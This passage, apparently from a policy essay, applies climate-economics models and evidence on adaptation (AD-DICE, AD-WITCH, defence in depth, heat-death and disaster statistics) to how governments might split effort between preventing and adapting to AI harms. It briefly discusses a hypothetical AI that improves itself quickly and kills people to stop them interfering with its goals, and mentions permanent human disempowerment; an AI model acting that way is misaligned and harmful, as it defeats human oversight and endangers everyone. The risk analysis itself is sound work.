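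The hardest conflict is within their own list of resilience policies. Most of these policies, including technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems, should help however AI turns out. Others, such as open model releases and wide access to powerful AI for defence, would help against ordinary misuse but, they acknowledge, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would adopt these cautiously and change course if the evidence changed. That would be difficult with open releases, because a government cannot recall a model once it has been released.

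## Economic models of how to divide effort between prevention and adaptation

Economists have tried to calculate how to divide effort between prevention and adaptation, a question that analogies leave open. They start from a distinction older than climate policy. Among the things people can do about a possible loss besides buying insurance, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) separates self-protection, which lowers the chance of the loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size.

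### Locks and safes

Suppose a shopkeeper faces a 10% chance each year of a burglary that would cost her £10,000, so her expected loss is £1,000. A better lock halves the chance, and a safe halves the loss. Either alone saves her £500 a year on average, but the two together save only £750, because each makes the other less valuable, as in the flood-prone town. If the safe costs £300 a year and the lock £350, she does best to buy only the safe, but if the price of the lock falls to £200, she does best to buy only the lock. Economists call two goods substitutes when a fall in the price of one makes people want less of the other.

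Ehrlich and Becker's result concerns market insurance, meaning insurance bought from a company. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarises the standard theory as predicting that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but could complement self-protection. For example, an insurer that charges less to shops with good locks gives shopkeepers a reason to buy both locks and insurance. Under this theory, cushioning a loss need not make people careless about its cause.

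It also doesn't show that cautious people should favour prevention. The safe reduces the shopkeeper's worst possible loss from £10,000 to £5,300, including the price of the safe. The £200 lock raises it to £10,200, because she may pay for the lock and be burgled anyway. Ehrlich and Becker suspected that people who enjoy risk might have as much reason to self-protect as people who avoid it. Caution alone therefore doesn't settle the choice, except when the loss would be so complete that the money spent on prevention would no longer matter to anyone, which is how many people think about extinction.

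In climate policy, cutting emissions is self-protection because it lowers the chance of damage, and raising a house's wiring is self-insurance because it limits the damage from a flood. With AI, adaptation matches self-insurance less closely. Bernardi and colleagues' framework counts a spam filter as adaptation, but the filter is self-protection because it lowers the chance that a phishing attack succeeds. Backups and rehearsed repair plans are clearer cases of self-insurance. *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, follows the usual practice in economics and uses "prevention" for both self-protection and self-insurance.

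Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, applied this way of thinking to climate change. They used the theory of endogenous risk, meaning risk that people can alter through their own choices, to study the best mix of cutting emissions and adapting. They start from the premise that private and collective adaptation changes the costs and benefits of public prevention, an effect policymakers often overlook. The IPCC's *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, part of its 2001 assessment, warns that governments that ignore private adaptation are likely to pay more than necessary for the same reduction in risk.

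A regulator could easily make the same mistake with AI by estimating the benefit of restricting voice cloning from the way banks work today. If banks are going to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity anyway, that estimate will be too high.

### Adaptation as a choice in a climate model

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which link the economy, emissions, warming and damage in one set of equations. A computer then searches for the policy that gives people the highest welfare over time. In one of these models, DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus, the damage estimates assumed that people would adapt as well as possible. The model had no separate variable for adaptation, so nobody could change how much people adapted.

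de Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, separated it out. They started with gross damage, the harm that warming would do if nobody adjusted. Adaptation removes some share *s* of this and leaves residual damage of gross damage × (1 − *s*). It also costs money. In their main version the cost, as a share of world output, is 0.115 × *s*^3.6. Removing 15% of the damage costs about 0.01% of output, removing 30% costs about 0.15%, and removing 60% costs about 1.8%. The cheap measures come first, and each doubling of *s* multiplies the cost by about 12. Removing all the damage would cost 11.5% of output, far more than it would save.

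With the published parameters, 2.3°C of warming causes gross damage of about 1.9% of output. The best level of adaptation removes about 30% of that damage, leaving 1.3% of output, and costs 0.16% of output. Adaptation thus reduces the total burden by roughly a fifth, to about 1.5% of output. Over the two centuries the model covers, the best level of adaptation removes between 9% and 45% of gross damage, and 33% on average.

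The 33% partly reflects an assumption. Drawing on earlier studies, de Bruin and colleagues required adaptation to remove between 30% and 80% of the damage at the 2.3°C point, and the result fell near the bottom of that range. An earlier model, PAGE, shows how much such assumptions matter. Its developers assumed that aggressive adaptation could remove up to 90% of the initial impacts and that spending €0.5 trillion would avoid €17.5 trillion of harm, so they concluded that aggressive adaptation was worthwhile. De Bruin and colleagues consider those figures unrealistic.

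They then compared four policies. Combining adaptation with emission cuts gave the highest welfare, followed by adaptation alone, emission cuts alone and no action. They concluded that adaptation reduces costs the most until about 2100, and emission cuts do so afterwards. Emission cuts bring few of their benefits in the first 60 years because the carbon cycle and the climate respond slowly.

The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the model gives to future welfare. De Bruin and colleagues tried initial discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 4.5% a year, where a higher rate gives future welfare less weight. The best policy contained more adaptation and less prevention at higher rates. They also warn that policymakers who look only at the near future may invest too much in adaptation and too little in cutting emissions.

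This part of the result applies poorly to AI, where prevention can often take effect sooner than adaptation. When it does, an impatient government would have a reason to favour prevention.

The model has other gaps, several of which de Bruin and colleagues point out. It treats the world as one region with perfect markets and ignores uncertainty and irreversible change. They add that if emissions set off the collapse of an ice sheet, adaptation may be the only option left. *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009) uses the same model to examine what happens when people adapt by the wrong amount. It finds that substantial overspending on adaptation is especially harmful, because each further reduction in damage costs much more than the last.

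### Defences that take decades to build

AD-DICE also assumes that the costs and benefits of adaptation fall in the same decade. That is reasonable for sunblock, air conditioning and a change of crops, but not for a sea wall. *Plan or React?* (Agrawala, Bosello and colleagues, 2011) therefore distinguishes "flow" adaptation, whose costs and benefits fall in the same period, from "stock" adaptation, which requires investment now and gives protection for decades. It includes both in a revised AD-DICE and in a second model, AD-WITCH, which divides the world into 12 regions.

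Preparing in advance and responding afterward can partly replace each other, but combining them works best. For example, farmers can change their planting times in response to drought, and this helps more if someone has already built an irrigation system. AD-WITCH also includes adaptive capacity, which makes every other measure more effective. This capacity can be specific, such as research on drought-resistant crops, or generic, such as education and public health. Agrawala and colleagues treat specific and generic capacity as complements, since an early warning system does little good without trained staff and stable institutions.

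A study using the economic models AD-WITCH and AD-DICE found that the cheapest response combines substantial emission cuts with flow adaptation, stock adaptation and investment in capacity. The study describes its results as exploratory, because data on adaptation are scarce and the models need bold assumptions. One assumption concerns how the cost of protection changes as the economy grows. In AD-WITCH, the same dyke protects an increasingly valuable town at no extra cost, while in AD-DICE the cost rises with the economy. Defences against AI can follow either pattern. A repair to a widely used piece of software can protect every new user at almost no extra cost, but each additional hospital needs its own staff training and backup systems.

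Accounting for the time adaptation takes to build changes when it should happen relative to emission cuts. In *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013) used the AD-WITCH model and found that the cheapest way to stabilise greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide was to cut emissions early and spend heavily on adaptation a few decades later. They conclude that being able to adapt makes climate policy cheaper but does not justify postponing emission cuts.

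Because a fixed target already determines most of the prevention that has to happen, the exercise is good evidence about timing but weak evidence about how much prevention is worthwhile. The same three economists also wrote a study for the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares policies by their costs and benefits. According to the centre's summary of the subject, adaptation reduces climate damage more than carbon cuts do, whatever the costs. The two publications could seem to give nearly opposite advice because one is about when to act if the world has to meet a target, and the other is about which policy avoids more damage.

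Most of these models describe damage that grows smoothly with temperature. *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change* (Tsur and Zemel, 2015) models sudden catastrophes instead. In its model, cutting emissions delays or prevents the catastrophe, and adaptation reduces the harm if it happens. A dangerous AI capability is closer to this case, because it may do little harm for years and then a great deal at once. Prevention can therefore be valuable even if it only postpones the event.

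### When prevention makes adaptation cheaper

Bosello and colleagues call adaptation and emission cuts complements, while de Bruin and colleagues call them substitutes. Much of the disagreement is about what "complements" means. According to *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013), people often mean only that it is usually best to do some of each, which simple economic analysis supports. In the stricter technical sense, the two are complements if a fall in the cost of cutting emissions would lead a sensible planner to do more adaptation as well. Ingham and colleagues tested a range of models and found that the two are generally substitutes in this sense. They can be complements in the special case where the cost of adapting depends on how much emissions are cut.

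The special case, in which cheaper prevention leads to more adaptation, may be common in AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stockpile of protective equipment is worth £20 million to a government, and that preparing it would cost £10 million over two years or £40 million over six months. The government will prepare the stockpile if a cheap delay in releasing a model gives it two years, but not if it has only six months. Toner's adaptation buffer and staged release both work this way. A successful permanent ban would instead reduce adaptation, because nobody would need the stockpile.

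### Global benefits and local costs

A single planner for the whole world would count every benefit of an emission cut, but real governments mostly count the benefits to their own country. The IPCC (2007) described the benefits of cutting emissions as global but hardly noticeable until around the middle of the century, and the benefits of adaptation as largely local or regional and sometimes immediate. Prevention is therefore a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including countries that contribute nothing.

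Suppose a country suffers 2% of the world's climate damage. If it spends £1 million on emission cuts that avoid £5 million of damage worldwide, it gets only £100,000 of the benefit. If it spends the same £1 million on flood walls that avoid £2 million of damage at home, it gets the full £2 million. It will build the walls, even though the emission cuts would do more good. If 50 such countries agreed to spend £1 million each on emission cuts, each would avoid £5 million of damage. Without an agreement, each does better by leaving the cuts to the others.

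AD-WITCH can represent this problem because each region can pursue its own welfare and take the other regions' choices as given, whereas DICE has only a single planner. A single-planner model is a reasonable guide to what the world should do, but it probably overstates how much prevention governments will deliver. When cooperation is unlikely, a country has good reason to adapt more than the global optimum requires.

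Adaptation sometimes requires public action too. De Bruin and colleagues point out that the public lacks information about climate effects and markets can't provide many of the large projects. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010) observe in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* that public goods such as dams and national defence are useful mainly because they insure people against hazards. Residents who expect their neighbours to pay for a dam have a reason not to contribute, much as countries have a reason not to cut emissions if they expect others to.

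For AI, the incentives differ from the climate case in two ways. First, a few states could do most of the prevention, and they are large enough to keep much of the benefit. A country that would suffer 25% of the harm would gain £1.25 million from the £1 million of prevention in the example, so it could be worth acting alone, though it would still get more from the wall. Second, many defences against AI misuse, such as software repairs, vaccine designs and systems for detecting new diseases, help people far beyond the country that pays for them, so governments may underfund these too. Staff training and local backups are more like the flood wall, because they mainly protect the country that pays for them. So the usual claim that prevention needs international cooperation and adaptation doesn't is less reliable for AI than for climate change.

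### Layers of defence against extinction

Welfare models such as DICE handle ordinary losses better than human extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) proposes a simpler way to think about extinction, using three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response lowers the chance that it grows into a severe global catastrophe. Resilience, which the paper defines more narrowly than most writers on AI do, lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery.

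A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction. If *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction, the probability of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. With invented values of 20%, 50% and 10%, *p* is 1%.

Halving any of the three factors halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative changes by asking which factor they can halve the most times with the money available. Absolute changes are misleading because, in this example, cutting *c* by five percentage points reduces *p* to 0.75%, while cutting *e* by the same amount reduces it to 0.5%.

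They recommend spreading a large budget across all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. With a small budget, it may be best to focus on one. They also advise against spending on a layer that can do almost nothing. For example, a large asteroid impact does global damage from the start, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food supplies for afterwards than on response.

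One example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Few people would foresee the danger, the harm could grow in a single step, and the system could anticipate the survivors' plans. They don't work out a budget for this case, but their rule about futile layers suggests that most of the money should go to prevention. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, spreads in many smaller steps, which gives people more chances to respond, and it may not reach isolated communities. Response and resilience therefore both deserve substantial funding.

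The framework covers how to divide money between layers for a given risk, but not how to divide it between risks. It also omits interactions between the layers, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, for example, that travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow the research that would make the disease survivable. Finally, the framework counts only extinction. A remote shelter might halve *e* but do nothing for the billions of people who die outside it. Preventing the catastrophe would save them too, so anyone who also cares about disasters short of extinction should put more weight on the earlier layers.

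### Ten units of effort

A small model brings these points together. It is an illustration and not an estimate. A planner has ten units of effort to divide between prevention, P, and adaptation, A, so P + A = 10. There are two kinds of harm. R is harm that adaptation can reduce, and U is harm that it cannot. The expected loss is

exp(−aP) × [R exp(−bA) + U]

Here *a* and *b* measure how effective prevention and adaptation are. With *a* = 0.2, each unit of prevention removes about 18% of the remaining expected loss, both R and U. With *b* = 0.3, each unit of adaptation removes a larger share of the remaining R, about 26%, but leaves U unchanged.

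To find the best split, substitute P = 10 − A and look for the point where moving a little more effort to adaptation neither raises nor lowers the loss. At that point

b × R exp(−bA) = a × [R exp(−bA) + U]

The left side is the gain from slightly more adaptation, and the right side is the loss from slightly less prevention. Rearranging gives, for *b* greater than *a*,

A = (1/b) × ln[(b − a)R / (aU)]

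where ln is the natural logarithm and A has to stay between 0 and 10. In words, the planner should keep adapting until the harm that adaptation can still reduce has fallen to a fraction *a*/*b* of all the remaining harm, and spend the rest on prevention. With these values the fraction is two thirds. If *a* is at least as large as *b* and U is above zero, everything should go to prevention.

| R/U | Best A when prevention is stronger (a = 0.2) | Best A when prevention is weaker (a = 0.1) |
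|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 10 (at the limit) |

The first lesson is that the effectiveness of adaptation is not enough to decide the question. Adaptation is equally effective throughout the table, yet the best amount of it runs from none to everything. When *a* is 0.2, the planner should not adapt at all if a third or more of the original harm is beyond its reach. If prevention weakens to 0.1, the same planner should put almost half the effort into adaptation. (Reviews of the limits to adaptation give some idea of how large U is for climate change.)

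This also helps show where people disagree about AI. Toner's argument that a given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year is a claim that *a* is low and falling. Scher and colleagues' argument that nobody could adapt to permanent disempowerment is a claim that U is very large. Both can be right, in which case the best split between prevention and adaptation depends on the sizes of *a* and U.

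The second lesson is that relying too much on adaptation increases the expected loss much more when a lot of the harm is beyond adaptation's reach. With R = 10, U = 1 and the stronger prevention, the best split leaves an expected loss of 1.187, an even split leaves 1.189, and putting everything into either side leaves about 1.5. A planner with rough estimates of these values therefore doesn't need the exact split. But if R is only 2, an even split leaves a loss 31% above the best one, and relying entirely on adaptation leaves a loss 2.7 times as large as the best one.

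Splitting effort between prevention and adaptation can be best in this model only because U is not zero. If U were zero, each unit of effort would remove the same fraction of the remaining loss, and the planner should put all ten units into whichever side was more effective. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues derive their mixture from diminishing returns within each layer, but in this model only adaptation has diminishing returns. Adding them to prevention would make it less common for the best plan to put all or nearly all effort into one side.

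### Uncertainty, learning, adversaries and delay

The planner in the example knows U, but nobody knows it for AI. Suppose R is 10, *a* is 0.2, and U is probably 1 but has a 5% chance of being 81. The average U is then 5, so R/U is 2 and the best amount of adaptation falls from 5.4 to zero. If the chance is 0.5%, the average is 1.4 and the best A is 4.2. As with Weitzman's reasoning, the answer depends heavily on a guess about an unlikely catastrophe. Under deep uncertainty, when there is no good basis for choosing between such figures, people can use the formula to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

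The example also has only one decision, while real planners make several and learn between them. Courbage and colleagues reserve the word "precaution" for action against a possible harm when information is limited now but may improve later. A government in that position should value choices it can reverse, such as holding back a model for a year while testers examine it. But if it waits for better information before starting to adapt, a defence that takes five years to build may arrive too late.

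Adversaries can change both *a* and *b*. If criminals find ways around defences and lower *b* from 0.3 to 0.25, the best A falls from 5.4 to 3.7 (with R/U at 10 and *a* at 0.2). If they also smuggle chips and steal model weights, *a* falls too. When both are a quarter below their original values, the best A rises from 5.4 to 7.2, because cutting the reducible harm to the same fraction now takes more effort. Working out which way the budget should move therefore requires evidence about which kind of effort adversaries undermine more, not just knowledge that they respond.

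The model's most important omission for AI is that prevention can delay the danger and so give adaptation time to work. In the model, prevention only shrinks the loss and never makes adaptation more effective. If prevention is weak (*a* = 0.1) and R/U is 10, the table's best split puts all the effort into adaptation. That changes if adaptation needs time, so that *b* is 0.3 only when at least three of the ten units go to prevention, and 0.1 otherwise. The best split is then three units of prevention and seven of adaptation. With R = 10 and U = 1, the expected loss is about 1.6, compared with 4.7 for all adaptation and 4.0 for all prevention. The three units of prevention do little to reduce the danger directly, but they make the other seven much more effective.

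## Statistical studies of whether societies become less vulnerable over time

In the model with ten units of effort, the amount of harm each unit of adaptation removes was an assumption. Economists can estimate something close to this amount from records of climate hazards, because heat waves, floods and storms recur. They measure how much harm a hazard of a given size does, then check whether that harm shrinks over the decades, or is smaller in places that are richer or more used to the hazard.

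### Measuring harm from a hazard of fixed size

A count of deaths can be a misleading measure of vulnerability, because it also depends on how often the hazard occurs. In an invented example, a city had 5 very hot days and 50 heat deaths a year in the 1970s, and now has 20 such days and 100 deaths a year. The city has adapted, so deaths per hot day have fallen from 10 to 5, but total deaths have doubled because there are four times as many hot days.

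To estimate deaths per hot day, researchers compare each place with itself. If Illinois has more deaths than usual in its hotter Julys, after allowing for whatever happened across the whole country in those months, heat is the likely cause. In its simplest form the equation is

deaths = β × hot days + usual level for the place + usual level for the year + error

Researchers estimate β separately for each decade. If β falls, a hot day does less harm than it used to. The decline can come from any change that reduces harm, including faster ambulances and sturdier houses that were not built with the climate in mind. This method can't separate the effects of these changes.

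Adaptation to temperature is harder to measure because cold kills people too, and a country might protect people on its hottest days while becoming more sensitive to mild ones. *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a broader measure, the effect of making every day 1°C warmer, averaged over the temperatures people experience. Moderate days count for a lot in this average because there are so many of them.

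### Air conditioning and heat deaths

The clearest fall in sensitivity was in the United States. Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, found that the effect of a day averaging above 80°F (27°C) on deaths fell by 75% over the twentieth century, almost entirely after 1960.

A 2015 version of the study used digitised monthly death counts for each state, going back to 1900 where records existed, and sorted days into ten bands by average temperature. It added up the effect of a hot day over two months, so that deaths which heat brought forward by a week or two would mostly cancel out. One extra day averaging above 90°F (32°C) raised the monthly death rate by 2.16% between 1931 and 1959, but by only 0.34% between 1960 and 2004. The study estimates that about 14,000 more Americans would die each year if heat were still as dangerous as it was before 1960.

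Of the three explanations tested (electricity in the home, the number of doctors and home air conditioning), only air conditioning had a clear effect. About 12% of households had it in 1960, 55% in 1980 and 87% in 2004.

Because air conditioners weren't assigned at random, Barreca and colleagues checked whether something else could have caused the decline in heat deaths. Air conditioning made no difference to deaths on days below 80°F. It reduced deaths from heart and lung disease, which heat makes worse, but not deaths from car accidents, and it helped people over 65 the most. These results fit their explanation, but much of the improvement on days between 80°F and 89°F seems to have come before air conditioning was common, and they extrapolated ownership after 1980 from the trend of the 1970s. Their conclusion that air conditioning explains essentially the whole decline may be a little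 strong, but air conditioning surely saved many lives.

Most people presumably bought air conditioners to be comfortable, so the spread of air conditioning was a case of autonomous adaptation. Some protection against AI misuse could spread the same way. Passkeys, for example, let people log in with a fingerprint, which is quicker than typing a password and leaves no password for a phisher to steal. But even though people wanted air conditioning, it took more than four decades to spread from 12% of American homes to 87%.

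Researchers disagree about whether the progress has lasted. *Heat-related mortality and adaptation to heat in the United States*, a study of American cities, found that the deaths attributable to each 10°F rise in temperature fell from 51 per 1,000 deaths in 1987 to 19 in 2005. Deschenes, in *The Impact of Climate Change on Mortality in the United States*, found that the decline continued up to 2019. Burke and colleagues, using county records since 1968, also find that extreme heat became less deadly through the 2000s, but that its effect then rebounded to only slightly below its level in the 1970s and 1980s. Progress may have stalled because once nearly every home has air conditioning, installing more can add little protection. Burke and colleagues also note that poorer American households often turn their air conditioning down on hot days because they can't afford to run it.

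### What experience and income buy

Records over time show how fast people have adapted, but comparisons between places give a better idea of how far they might eventually adapt. *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 399 million deaths in 41 countries to examine how the effect of a hot day varies with income and local climate.

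Houston and Seattle are both rich, but Houston is used to heat. A day above 30°C causes 1.8 more deaths per 100,000 elderly people in Seattle than in Houston. Carleton and colleagues use patterns like this to predict how Seattle would cope if it became as warm as Houston, and do the same for more than 24,000 regions. Their projections for 2100, assuming that emissions stay high, show how much each kind of protection contributes:

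| What the projection includes | Extra deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Today's incomes and today's level of adaptation | 221 |
| Growing incomes | 104 |
| Growing incomes and adaptation to the warmer climate | 73 |
| The same, with the cost of adapting counted as deaths | 85 |

No one keeps accounts of what people spend on coping with heat, so Carleton and colleagues infer the cost in the last row from behaviour. If people in Seattle could protect themselves as well as people in Houston do but choose not to, the protection must cost them more than it is worth in their cooler climate. Carleton and colleagues convert this cost into deaths using a standard money value for the risk of dying, and get about 11 per 100,000. The method assumes that people know the danger and can afford to respond. If people do too little because they are unaware of the danger or too poor to respond,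 the method wrongly attributes this to a high cost of protection.

Income growth accounts for most of the reduction in deaths in this projection. It prevents 117 deaths per 100,000, while adapting to the new climate prevents another 31, or about 20 after subtracting the cost. If emissions follow a moderate path and the world warms by 2.4°C instead of 4.5°C, the total burden falls by 84%, to about 14 per 100,000. A society can therefore adapt about as well as people ever have, and preventing warming could still avoid most of the harm that remains. The 84% figure leaves out the cost of cutting emissions and uses a severe high-emissions path as its baseline, so it doesn't show that prevention is more cost-effective than adaptation.

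The results for farming are less encouraging. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) covers six staple crops that provide two thirds of the world's crop calories, across 12,658 regions. It estimates how yields respond to weather and how that response varies with farmers' climate and income. After accounting for how farmers actually adapt, it finds that each 1°C of global warming reduces production by 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. If emissions stay high, adaptation and rising incomes together offset 23% of global losses in 2050 and 34% by the end of the century. With moderate emissions, they offset only 6% and 12%.

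The largest losses fall on today's breadbaskets, such as the American Midwest, where good growing weather has given farmers little reason to adapt. Mild weather has likewise left Seattle vulnerable to heat. The equivalent for AI would be organisations that no competent attacker has bothered to target, such as a small-town water utility. Their clean record is very weak evidence of how they would cope once AI makes them easy to attack.

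### Sensitivity across 21 outcomes

Burke and colleagues put the question most directly. They took 21 combinations of a climate hazard and an outcome, each with at least 20 years of records, and tested whether the harm from a fixed change in climate had fallen. It had fallen in 6, risen in 5 and shown no statistically significant change in 10. Some of their findings are:

| Outcome | Change in the effect of a fixed hazard |
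|---|---|
| Violent crime in the US (heat) | Down about a third since the 1980s, but level for the last 20 years |
| Deaths from injuries in the US (heat) | About a third lower since 1990, but rising again in the latest decade |
| Incomes in the US (temperature) | 20–30% smaller than in earlier periods |
| Maize and soybean yields in Brazil (heat) | Roughly doubled since the 1970s |
| Civil conflict in Africa (heat) | Substantially larger in the latest decade |
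| Deaths in the US in the 15 years after a tropical cyclone | Little change since the 1950s |
| Economic growth worldwide after tropical cyclones | No sign of a fall |

The estimates behind the 10 unclear results are too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement or a real deterioration, so they don't show that nothing changed. Burke and colleagues also don't say that particular measures fail. France took action after a heat wave in 2003 killed thousands of people, and heat there has become much less deadly. But France was unusually vulnerable before the 2010s, and its progress has only brought it level with the rest of Europe.

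Several of the proposed explanations for the lack of progress would apply to any hazard. People may not know they are at risk, or may be unable to borrow the money for protection. They may also have already taken every measure worth its cost, so that sensitivity won't fall until protection gets cheaper or the danger grows. People also have goals other than safety. American farmers who plant maize more densely harvest more in a normal year but lose more in a drought, and insurance against bad years makes dense planting more attractive. Companies could easily make the same trade with AI. A hospital that runs its scheduling, records and pharmacy through one AI system may treat more patients on ordinary days but shut down completely when somebody hacks the system.

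### Deaths in disasters

The best evidence of adaptation comes from deaths in sudden disasters. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) uses a worldwide database kept by the insurer Munich Re. It divides deaths by the number of people exposed to each hazard, and economic losses by the part of the economy exposed. Between 1980–89 and 2007–16, the global average death rate fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level, and the loss rate to about a fifth. Death rates in poorer countries fell towards those of richer ones, though a considerable gap remains.

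This is a looser test than the one Burke and colleagues apply. Dividing by the number of people exposed accounts for population growth but not for severity, since a shallow flood and a deep one can reach the same number of people. A few very large disasters can also dominate a decade's figures. Still, other records also suggest that vulnerability has fallen. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* cites the World Meteorological Organization's finding that deaths from weather disasters fell by almost two-thirds between 1970 and 2019. Deltares' *New evidence* reports that storm surges in growing coastal cities now kill a much smaller share of the people exposed.

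The databases mostly record what is visible straight after the event. They leave out lost jobs, interrupted business and delayed health effects, as ClimateChangePost (2019) notes in its summary of Formetta and Feyen. This omission probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Burke and colleagues, who find no improvement in the death toll of American cyclones when it is counted over the 15 years after the storm. Societies have become good at getting people out of a storm's way, but they are not clearly better at dealing with the years of lost income and disrupted medical care that follow.

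### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh is the best-known success. In 1970, when the country was still East Pakistan, a cyclone flooded the low-lying delta with seawater and killed at least 300,000 people. Another killed about 140,000 in 1991. Cyclone Sidr killed about 4,000 in 2007, and Cyclone Amphan killed a few dozen people in the country in 2020, even though the population had more than doubled since 1970.

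Much of Bangladesh's protection against cyclones was simple. In the early 1970s the government and the Red Crescent set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers carry warnings from village to village with flags and megaphones. Engineers had been building coastal embankments since the 1960s, mainly to keep salt water off farmland. When a cyclone struck in 1991, the volunteers gave their warnings, but 140,000 people died, largely because the concrete shelters could hold only a small fraction of those in danger. The government and foreign donors built thousands more shelters over the following decades, many of which also serve as schools. By 2020 the country could move more than two million people before a storm arrived.

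The death tolls exaggerate the achievement a little because the storms differed. Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a huge, sparsely populated mangrove forest that absorbed some of the surge. But differences between the storms can't account for a fall of around 99%. Saving lives was easier than saving property, as Sidr still did more than a billion dollars of damage.

The useful part of this history for AI is the twenty years between the first warnings and the disaster of 1991. A warning does little for people who have nowhere to go, or for a water company with no staff to install a fix. The rest of the history is harder to copy, because Bangladesh learned from two catastrophes that together killed more than 400,000 people, and it had about half a century in which the hazard stayed much the same.

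### The second flood

If experience teaches people to prepare, a place should handle a second disaster better than the first. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) examines 45 pairs of events, each made up of two floods or two droughts in the same area. Researchers scored the change in hazard, exposure, vulnerability, management and impact between the two events, from a large decrease to a large increase.

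Better management generally reduced the harm. But when the second event was much more severe than the first, it almost always did more harm. People had designed their defences for the events they had already seen, and the water rose above the levees or the drought outlasted the reservoirs. Only two places suffered less from a more severe second event: Barcelona, in a pair of flash floods, and the Danube basin in Austria and Germany. Kreibich and colleagues credit better governance and heavy investment in several kinds of protection at once.

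The pairs are not a random sample, and scores are cruder than measurements. The result is still one of the most relevant in climate research to AI, because each generation of models can do things that the last one could not. A bank that trains its staff on last year's fraudulent messages is like a town that builds its levee to the height of the last flood. The two exceptions show that a place can prepare beyond its own experience, but they are only 2 of the 45 pairs. Tests of frontier models during the adaptation buffer could show AI defenders how severe the next attack might be, but they would then have to spend money preparing for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

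### Two readings of the same record

Brown, writing in *Breakthrough Journal*, thinks adaptation has a much better record than its reputation suggests. In most of the world, crop yields have risen and deaths from famine, malaria and disasters have fallen while the planet warmed. He gives most of the credit to wealth and technology. Burgess, Brown and colleagues argue in *The economics of climate adaptation optimism* that economic development usually affects such outcomes more than the climate does. Burgess says in a summary of that paper, *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, that the difference is often tenfold or more. Brazilian cereal yields have more than tripled in 50 years, even though Burke and colleagues find Brazilian maize and soybeans more sensitive to heat.

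Both findings can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field used to yield 1 tonne in a normal year and lose 10% of that in a hot one, and now yields 3 tonnes and loses 20%. The farmer's hot-year harvest has risen from 0.9 tonnes to 2.4, so she is far better off, even though her sensitivity to heat, measured as the share of the crop lost, has doubled.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. Anyone considering prevention that would slow economic growth should worry about losing the extra tonnes, as Burgess and colleagues rightly insist. But the value of preventing a hot year is the harvest that the hot year would destroy, which has risen from 0.1 tonnes to 0.6. Growth has made the farmer richer and given her more to lose, so it is a poor argument against prevention that costs little.

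The best evidence that societies become less vulnerable comes from deaths in sudden disasters and, at least until the 2000s, American deaths from heat. In these cases the danger was obvious, the remedy was known and people with money could buy it. The best evidence against comes from crops, civil conflict and the long aftermath of cyclones, where remedies are expensive or unknown. By that standard, AI-enabled phishing looks more like heat, and an engineered pandemic looks more like the harder cases.

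### Hazards without precedent

Estimating β requires a hazard that has happened many times. Even then, the estimate can be wrong for events outside the recorded range. Suppose a town has a five-metre levee and has had floods of three, four and five metres, none of which did damage. A statistical study would find that the town isn't sensitive to floods, even though a six-metre flood would put it under water.

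Governments also can't tell from these studies what to do next. A fall in β combines the effects of everything that changed over the period, and most of the studies don't measure what the protection cost. *Adaptation to Climate Change* (Carleton, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), a review by economists in the field, concludes that adaptation research offers relatively little guidance for policy.

For AI, the climate record therefore provides some evidence about how well adaptation works against familiar, recurring harms such as fraud and break-ins. It suggests that adaptation can be very effective but is often slow and patchy. It provides almost no evidence about harms that adaptation can't reduce at all.

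### An equivalent measure for AI

Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation describes what to measure. For voice cloning, it would be the amount people lose to fraud when a given number of criminals have access to a tool of a given quality. If that amount falls over time, society is adapting.

Total losses are a bad substitute for a measure of vulnerability because they also depend on the number of attempts. They equal the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from each success. Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals make 1 million cloned calls in one year, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim £500, for a total of £10 million. Two years later they make 5 million calls, 1% succeed and each success still costs £500. Total losses have risen to £25 million, although each call is half as likely to work.

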